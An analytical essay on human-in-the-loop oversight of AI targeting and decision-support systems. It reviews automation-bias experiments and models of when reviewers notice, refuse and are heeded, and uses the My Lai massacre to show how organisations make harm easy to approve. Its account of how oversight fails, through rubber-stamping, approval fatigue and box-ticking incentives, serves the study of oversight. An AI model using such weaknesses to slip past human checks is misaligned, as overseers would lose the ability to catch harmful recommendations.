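# Human-in-the-loop control when the humans are unaccountable

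## What a human in the loop is supposed to do

In human-in-the-loop control, an AI system's recommendation takes effect only after a person approves it. Armies rely on it when software recommends targets, and insurers rely on it when software recommends denying a claim. Its appeal is that the system may be fast and often right, but a person can still reject what it recommends.

Approval is usually a small act. Suppose software analyzes phone records and drone footage, then shows a targeting officer a house with a map reference, a confidence score and a button marked "approve". The officer presses the button, and minutes later an aircraft destroys the house. It turns out that only a family lived there. A human was in the loop throughout, but whether that gave the family any protection depends on things the screen doesn't show, such as what happens to officers who decline and whether anyone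 will ever ask this one for an explanation.

The officer here is the reviewer, the person whose approval the arrangement requires. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, including the reviewer and those who command the reviewer. Oversight is harder when the operator wants the harm or does not much mind it. People who discuss human oversight often assume that the operator acts in good faith, and ask only whether the reviewer can keep up with the machine.

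### In, on and out of the loop

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If that person does nothing, the strike goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it does not. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The labels depend on where one draws the loop. Providence, an American magazine, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and calculates the interception. A human is in the loop if it includes the release, but not if it covers only the final pursuit. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, adds the case of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so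 little time to do it that some observers consider the human out of the loop altogether. DiNapoli's wider complaint is that the term sets no minimum level of involvement, so anyone present in the decision cycle qualifies, even if they are asleep.

Orders can also change the human's role in operating the same machine. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to the company's chief executive, crews in the field have used it with a human making the final decision on each target. This is somewhat reassuring, but an organization that can require that decision by policy can presumably remove the requirement the same way.

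The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. A decision-support system only makes recommendations and leaves the formal decision to a person. Public debate has mostly been about the weapons, but decision-support systems now do much of the choosing. DiNapoli describes three American tools from a 2020 demonstration, none of them a weapon. TITAN compiles data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in that data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches the targets with weapons. With tools like these, the reviewer's approval may be the only point at which a person considers the target as a whole.

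### The jobs people give to the human

A rule that puts a person in the loop can serve quite different purposes, and the people who write such rules rarely specify which. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists nine. It uses "human in the loop" broadly, for anyone involved in a single decision made together with an algorithm, so the list also covers people on the loop.

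The most familiar job of a human in the loop is correcting errors. A cautionary example is MIDAS, which Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It sent automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked, and when no answer came it began to take money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a human reviewer. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is a rough guide to what the reviewers contributed. It suggests that they helped a good deal but still let through many false accusations.

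A related job is to apply judgment. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is usually sensible, but a Jehovah's Witness may refuse them. A physician who knows the patient can adjust for that. People may also correct for bias, or give reasons that the person affected can understand and contest.

A human in the loop can also serve to add friction, in which case the human's slowness is the benefit. Crootof and colleagues mention that requiring human approval for individual trades could restrain high-frequency trading. Similarly, a targeting officer who must open and read a file slows a bombing campaign, whatever the officer decides.

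According to the argument from dignity, a person should make any serious decision about another person, because a machine's decision reduces its subject to a data profile. In the stronger version of the argument, a human's presence is enough to show respect. The three professors find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human has to do something useful, such as hear the subject's side. A reviewer who clears cases without reading them fits poorly with either version.

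A person in the loop also gives the law and the public someone to hold responsible. A reviewer who had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision should answer for it. But blame can also fall on someone who had none of these. The researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human absorbs the blame, shielding the system and the more distant people who built, bought or deployed it.

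Carrying blame is the only job on this list that a person can do without doing any of the others, because it requires only their name on the approval. Correcting errors requires information, friction requires time, and dignity requires some attention to the individual case. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the USS John S. McCain, a US destroyer whose 2017 collision with another vessel killed ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced consequences. The Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of it.

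*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also classifies how these arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and warns against using the law to make scapegoats of people. In an experiment with a simulated oversight task, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than overseers who had a meaningful choice. Punishing people who had no such choice seems unlikely to make the next reviewer more careful.

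The term "crumple zone" describes a reviewer who is blamed but has no power. The officer in the invented case, who equally counts as a human in the loop, may be in the opposite position, able to stop the strike but with no prospect of being blamed for letting it through.

### What officials promise, and what the Pentagon requires

Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people increasingly regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that poorly designed oversight makes humans responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

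The wording of the promise varies little across the examples DiNapoli collects. A colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." The CIA's head of AI has said the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop." IBM advises that human-in-the-loop approaches "help ensure that an actual person is accountable." In November 2023, the Israeli military said the goal of its target-recommending system Habsora ("the Gospel") was a full match between the machine's recommendation and the identification by humans, which could mean either a double check or a wish for agreement.

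Makers of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, have adopted the same device, in which the agent pauses and asks for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, report that users end up approving prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue, and it can set in even when no one has bad intent.

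Some officials have been more open about the limits of keeping a human in the loop. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop for speed. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

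US policy does not promise a human in the loop for weapons in general. Providence describes defence officials repeatedly telling conference audiences that department policy will always keep one, and points out that this has never been the policy. The exception is nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

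For other weapons, the governing text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop. The requirement applies to the weapon's design, so a commander may exercise judgment when deploying the weapon and leave each later target to the machine. The word "appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", with no single level that suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version.

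The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and it requires those who use the weapons to follow the law of war. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, such as a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary bomb. The directive is the best-known American rule on human judgment in the use of force, yet it would not cover the approval screen in the invented case.

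The wording above dates from 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September, but no new text seems to have been made public by early December. Congress may write the old phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. There have also been public quarrels over the definitions, including one in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

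Critics of the American phrase often prefer "meaningful human control". States have not agreed on what that means either, but DiNapoli gives definitions from four organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross. They include things like predictable technology, good information and a chance to intervene. Only the definition from the campaign group Article 36 includes accountability, and none of the four covers whether the person in control wants to prevent unlawful harm. DiNapoli's own baseline is that a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes, so an officer who understood the outcome, could have changed it and was content with it would meet that baseline.

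### Four conditions for effective oversight

A fuller account comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who reliably does that. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

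- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this test, and so does a workplace where people routinely ignore the overseer's actions.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and the action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course and carry it out. Exhaustion can defeat this, as can a job so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
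- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. A hospital may need different amounts than an air force.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that having a responsible human in the loop doesn't prove a system is safe. A reviewer can know what the system proposes, have full power to stop it, be in complete command of the decision, and still approve the harm. That reviewer is entirely responsible but useless as a safeguard. Their example is a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, which makes the outcome worse than if the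 software had decided alone.

The fourth condition fails when the operator is the source of the danger, and it is the one engineers can do least about. Better displays improve the operator's knowledge, and a working stop button gives the operator power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interface design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. That seems plausible for a bored reviewer, but much less so for one whose promotion depends on the number of approvals.

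The phrase "fitting intentions" also poses a problem. The formal definition refers to intentions that fit the person's role "or some other relevant standard". If the operator defines the role as clearing forty targets a day, an officer who intends to clear forty fully meets that standard. For the condition to be effective, the standard has to be based on reducing risk to the people the decision affects, whatever the job description requires.

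### Notice, refuse, be heeded

It helps to turn these conditions into a simple model. Suppose that a system makes a recommendation that would cause wrongful harm. For the approval step to stop it, three things must happen in order. Let N be the chance that the reviewer notices the problem, R the chance that the reviewer refuses, having noticed, and H the chance that the organisation heeds the refusal. Then

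chance that the harm is stopped = N × R × H.

Each chance is conditional on the step before it, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. N depends mainly on epistemic access, and H mainly on causal power. R depends mostly on intentions, but also on self-control.

With invented values of N = 0.4, R = 0.05 and H = 0.9, the reviewer notices 400 of 1,000 harmful recommendations and refuses 20 of those 400. Eighteen of those refusals are respected.

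| Case | N | R | H | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Reviewer notices twice as often | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| Reviewer refuses half of what is noticed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |

R offers the largest potential gain because it has the most room to improve. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but N could rise at most two and a half times and H by about a ninth, whereas R could rise twentyfold. If R stayed at 0.05, a reviewer who noticed every error, in an organisation that heeded every refusal, would still stop only 5 percent of the harm. Training and better screens, the usual remedies, mostly affect N.

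The model leaves out sound recommendations that a reviewer wrongly refuses, so a reviewer who refused everything would score very well on it. It also treats the factors as fixed, when in practice they probably lower one another. Someone who has seen colleagues' objections have no effect has less reason to object, and someone who doesn't intend to object has little reason to look closely.

Accountability, meaning that a person has to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, may affect all three factors. A reviewer who expects to justify an approval has a reason to examine it and to refuse a bad one, and a commander who expects to justify overruling an objection has a reason to heed it. But accountability can also discourage refusals. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer may let a known error stand if only overriding the system requires filing a report. Similarly,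 a reviewer who answers only to a superior who wants more strikes has to justify every refusal.

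## Whether reviewers notice errors

Psychologists have studied how well people notice a machine's errors (the N in N × R × H) since the 1990s, at first mostly in aircraft cockpits. They found that people who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking for themselves and instead follow its advice, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. Psychologists call this automation bias.

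### How automation bias works

In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. Suppose the software marks a house as a weapons store, but the file contains footage of children playing in the yard. The officer approves without opening the footage, or watches it and trusts the software over what it shows. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the software gave no warning. Suppose the software normally alerts the officer when people enter a building, but its camera feed has dropped out. The officer takes the lack of an alert to mean that the building is empty.

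For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

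Laziness or stupidity need not come into it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026), set out a model in which a perfectly rational person relies on an AI too much. The person can accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right after doing the work. A right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and doing the work costs effort λ. Then

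value of accepting = P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

value of working it out = P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

and the person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer would be right 90 percent of the time, the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and reviewing takes 1 unit of effort. If γ + β is 10, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 80 percent, so the reviewer does the work. If γ + β is 4, the threshold drops to 65 percent, and the reviewer accepts the AI's answer despite having much better judgment.

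The sum γ + β is the reviewer's personal stake in deciding correctly. It may be close to zero for a reviewer who will never hear of a wrongful approval again, and then almost any amount of checking is too much trouble. Conscience gives a reviewer a stake even without an outside penalty, so in this model it would count as part of β.

Time pressure makes checking more burdensome, which raises λ. Good performance builds trust, which raises the reviewer's estimate of P_AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After five hundred sound recommendations, reviewers feel that checking the next one is a waste of time, and they are usually right. A better system may therefore leave its reviewers less prepared for the errors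 that remain.

Sometimes people should defer to the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to keep out of the loop during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. Measuring bias therefore requires knowing how often people follow a machine, whether the machine was right, and whether the person could have told.

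### What people catch and what they miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each screen showed the original table, the figure and the rules for what counted, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Reviewers rarely have such good conditions, with all the evidence on one screen and a right answer to every case. Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing.

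Success depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the rules to catch. If targeting is at all similar, an officer might reliably spot a mistyped map reference and still miss that the man in the house does not legally count as a fighter. That would matter because legal judgment of this kind is a large part of the reason for having a person there.

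Beck and colleagues also tested the role of effort. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the other half only had to reject it. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. They also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, against 66 percent). The two kinds of mistake may roughly cancel out in a spreadsheet, but not in a bombing campaign, where a wrongful approval can kill a family and a wrongful refusal often only causes a delay. The result lends some support to Sterz and colleagues' worry about workplaces where only an override requires a report.

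The experiment also varied whether the first three figures participants saw were all wrong or all right, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they did afterwards. Their general attitude to AI, which many had reported in a survey a week earlier, mattered more. Sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, who let more errors through. An operator could therefore reduce objections by choosing enthusiastic reviewers, without telling anyone to approve anything.

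Professionals working in their own field do better, though not perfectly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 560 assisted judgments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 harmful switches were about 7 percent of all assisted judgments, in line with the 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical studies. On average, the AI still brought the experts' estimates closer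 to the truth.

The 7 percent figure is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the chance of being misled by a wrong estimate must be higher. But no group estimated a second time without the AI, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold just from looking at the same image again.

For half the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown, which is perhaps no shorter than some reported approval times in Gaza. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But with the countdown, the average error in those cases rose from about 19 to 28 percentage points, and the experts generally gave the AI's estimate more weight. More experienced experts relied on it less. The AI also made the experts more confident, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it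 more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the reviewer has checked.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in a simulated drone war. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

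In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Participants reversed 65 percent of the time even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box. Those who thought the robot intelligent reversed more often, and in the second experiment participants rated it, on average, as better at the task than themselves. They were somewhat less willing to reverse when they had first identified civilians, so the prospect of killing had some influence.

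The task tested memory, and participants had nothing to check once the symbols disappeared. The results apply most to reviewers whose screens show no independent evidence, and less to reviewers who have a full file but don't open it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

People are warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot reported following it blindly. People's written accounts of their trust may differ from what they do. Targeting software also usually estimates who is in a building rather than giving moral advice, and a person who would never let a computer decide whether a killing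 is justified may still accept that estimate.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

If trust is part of the problem, teaching reviewers about AI may not fix it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that a little knowledge may make things worse. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

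People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The estimate was 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers defer to AI more.

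Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the top end of the curve describes few people. The switching rate also counts switches after good and bad advice together. Most participants were poor at the task. The average score in the untimed practice rounds was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the apparent excess of trust may have been reasonable.

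Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers after 14 percent of suggestions, compared with 23 percent for the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as some evidence that military education improves judgment about when to trust a machine, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to stick to their answers.

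Kahn argues that militaries could become unusually good at managing automation bias, because they control how they train their people and test their systems. That seems right for a military that wants its reviewers to find errors. But a military could use the same control just as effectively to produce reviewers who don't look for them.

### Whether accountability helps

In the effort model, accountability should make reviewers check more because they have more to lose from a wrong decision. Early studies supported this. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that automation bias fell when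 participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who has to answer for the number of targets cleared is accountable for something other than accuracy or overall performance.

The results for professionals were less encouraging. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment with airline pilots in a flight simulator. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This link came from a post hoc analysis, and the causation could run either way, since careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected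 but that had not been there. A reviewer at an inquiry might likewise sincerely describe evidence that never appeared on the screen.

*Check the Box!*, a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues, gave people a dashboard on which an AI recommended job applicants. Participants who read beforehand that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. This is discouraging for any operator that relies on a line in the manual saying that the human remains responsible. But telling people they are responsible is a weak form of accountability, or perhaps none at all, if nobody will ask them to explain the decision.

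The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock offered an explanation for such mixed results in their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluding that accountability improves thinking only under specific conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how the person reached the decision than in how it turned out.

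The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. An officer who learns of an inquiry after a strike will look for reasons why approving it was sensible, whereas one who already expects questions when deciding may look for reasons not to approve it. Judging people by outcomes can also make them defensive, leading them to persist with a failing course in the hope of vindication, and it excuses reviewers who checked nothing but were lucky.

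Armies and insurers have the most difficulty with the condition about the audience's views. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know what their audience wants to hear often shift their views toward it without much thought. A targeting officer usually knows whether the commander wants more strikes, and a claims doctor usually knows whether the company wants more denials. Reviewers who answer only to such a superior may even do some extra work on the file, but only to find grounds for approval. Their approvals would then look better documented but be no more likely to be right.

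Even the right kind of accountability cannot supply knowledge or training that people lack, as Lerner and Tetlock noted. Most of Beck's participants who missed the rule-based errors would probably still have missed them with an examiner watching. A stronger motive is not enough for a reviewer who does not understand the law of targeting or cannot see where the software got its information.

### Whether paying for independent judgment helps

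An operator could also reward reviewers for being right. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. They suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or too unlikely to motivate them.

Holstein and colleagues tried paying for independent work itself, in an experiment with 180 people. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each with a suggestion from an AI and a rating of how confident it was. They could accept the suggestion at once, or choose to solve the image themselves, which took them to a new screen with sixteen options. The researchers divided them into three groups of 60:

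- The baseline group earned £0.06 for every correct answer, however they arrived at it.
- The static group earned £0.03 for every correct answer, plus £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves.
- The dynamic group earned £0.03 for every correct answer, plus £0.06 for solving it themselves, but the bonus was available only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

The most that anyone could earn was £1.80, whichever group they were in.

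| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where humans beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

With the static bonus, participants almost stopped accepting the AI's suggestions outright (top row), but in many cases they still submitted the AI's answer. Because the bonus was available on every image, they learned to collect it by clicking "solve" and entering the answer the AI had just given them. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, as in the baseline group, but several participants said they did this for the bonus. Accuracy fell slightly, including on the images where human judgment was most useful.

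An operator could easily make the same mistake by requiring reviewers to tick a box saying they had examined the evidence, or by counting the minutes a file stays open. Reviewers would tick the box and leave the file open without examining the evidence. Nominal approval would then be harder to detect, because the records would show an independent review.

The dynamic bonus worked better because it directed effort to the images where the AI was likely to be wrong. Accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points on images where humans were better than the AI, but by only one point overall. Participants also found the work more demanding and got through fewer images. The scheme depends on the AI's confidence ratings being reliable, and on someone finding out which answers were right. That may not happen after an air strike, because there may be nobody on the ground to check and the operator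 may prefer not to know.

In all three groups, pay depended on correct answers. The incentives that matter most for an unaccountable reviewer instead reward approval, whether or not it is right. The effort model can accommodate such incentives. Checking already takes time, and now it may also turn up a reason to refuse and put the reward at risk, so accepting the recommendation unexamined becomes even more attractive. None of the experiments described here tested a reward for approval, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it is hard to see why such a reward would make people more careful.

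### Whether laboratory subjects are a fair guide

Much of this evidence comes from people with little reason to care about the task. Among the experiments reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who want to finish quickly and have no stake in questions such as whether a stranger will commit another crime. The experiments that gave domain experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the effect in other studies arose because participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

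This is a good reason not to apply Holbrook's reversal rates to trained officers. The pathologists' 7 percent is probably a better guide to what competent people do when they care about the result, and it fits the finding that experience reduced their reliance on the AI. But experts may differ from crowd workers mainly in skill, in which case motive explains less than Ziadeh and Knoche suppose. The studies they compared differ in too many ways to separate the effects of skill and motive.

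If motive does explain much of the difference, the objection is less reassuring than it seems. A doctor reading a scan has a patient, a professional reputation and perhaps a lawsuit to think about. A reviewer whom nobody will question, and whose superiors want the answer to be yes, has the doctor's training but a stake in being right that is closer to the crowd worker's. Some such reviewers will check carefully anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. But an operator that cites experts' good performance as evidence for its own safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers also have the experts' reasons to check carefully.

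## Whether reviewers refuse when they do notice

A reviewer can examine a recommendation carefully, see that it would cause wrongful harm, and approve it anyway. A soldier did something close to this on 16 March 1968, in the Vietnamese hamlet that Americans called My Lai 4. Lieutenant William Calley left Private Paul Meadlo guarding a group of villagers, saying Meadlo knew what to do with them. *The My Lai Massacre* (Kelman and Hamilton, 1989) describes the group as women, children and old men, and Meadlo put their number at thirty to fifty. Calley came back ten or fifteen minutes later, asked why the villagers were not dead, and started shooting. Meadlo had had a clear view of them and time to think, but he joined in, crying as he fired.

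In the model N × R × H, this is a failure of R, the chance that someone who has noticed the harm refuses to go along with it. The usual remedies for inattention, such as clearer explanations and more time, do little here. A clearer explanation of why the software picked a house helps an officer who would refuse if the facts were plain, but not one who already understands the facts and intends to approve, except perhaps in wording the file.

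It is hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer missed the evidence or noticed it and approved anyway. The log records the same click in both cases, and a reviewer facing questions has a strong incentive to claim to have missed the evidence. Some reviewers probably also avoid looking because they suspect what they would find. Most of what is known about R therefore comes from outside AI, from massacres, laboratory experiments and surveys of soldiers.

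### How organisations make harm easy to approve

Kelman and Hamilton describe three processes that weaken the ordinary inhibition against killing. They focus on these because they doubt that hatred or sadism explains most massacres of this kind.

Authorisation relieves people of the feeling that the choice is theirs. It can be an explicit order or tacit approval, as when superiors make clear that they will not punish the act. At My Lai the orders were vague. The officer who planned the operation told his subordinates that the civilians would be at the market, and apparently never said what to do with any who were not. The army measured success mainly by counting enemy dead, and it commonly counted any Vietnamese its troops killed as Viet Cong. Calley therefore had some reason to think that his superiors expected a large number of dead, whatever they had ordered.

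Routinisation breaks the work into small steps, so people attend to the details of the job and moral questions come up less often. It also divides the task among offices, whose staff see the other offices working normally and conclude that nothing is wrong. Kelman and Hamilton think this works best on people who take part from a distance, at desks or in bomber cockpits. An approval screen fits this description closely, since it presents each case in the same layout with the same button and sits between analysts who only supply data and a pilot who only receives coordinates.

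Dehumanisation leads people to see victims only as a category, not as individuals who belong to a community. Both insults and paperwork contribute to this. Kelman and Hamilton describe bureaucrats who come to regard victims as bodies to enter in reports, on which their own productivity rates and promotions depend. A screen that shows a map reference and a confidence score could have some of the same effect, even if its designers meant no harm to the people at that location.

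A weakness of this account is that it starts from massacres and works backwards. Hospitals and air traffic control centres also run on authority and routine but rarely produce atrocities, so the processes alone cannot be enough to cause one. The processes also did not work on everyone at My Lai, where several soldiers under the same orders refused to shoot.

### Harm that nobody ordered

A particular harm can become common without commanders wanting it. Wood (2018), in *Rape as a Practice of War*, distinguishes violence that an armed organisation's commanders order or authorise as policy from violence that the organisation tolerates as a practice. A practice arises from soldiers' own motives and pressure from their peers, and commanders neither promote it nor effectively forbid it.

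In My Lai and the surrounding village, US troops killed hundreds of civilians and raped at least twenty women and girls. Soldiers told investigators that they had understood the killing to be ordered or at least authorised, but none said that about the rapes. The commander on the ground ordered his men to kill but ordered one soldier not to commit a rape.

In Wood's scheme, a commander can promote a form of violence, tolerate it, or effectively prohibit it. Toleration is the default because it requires no action. Prohibition requires consistent punishment, or training thorough enough that soldiers find the act unacceptable. A written ban alone is not enough. Wood's clearest example is sexual assault within the US military, which has persisted despite two decades of "zero tolerance" policies. In the year from September 2013, almost 5 percent of active-duty servicewomen experienced a sexual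 assault, and peers and unit leaders often retaliated against those who reported one.

Wood developed the distinction for rape but thinks it applies to political violence generally, and it seems to fit careless or knowingly wrongful approvals. A unit's manual may require a full review of every target while its officers learn from one another that a glance is enough and that only difficult people refuse to approve. No one has ordered anything unlawful, so a reviewer who refuses is resisting colleagues' habits, which may be as hard as resisting a command.

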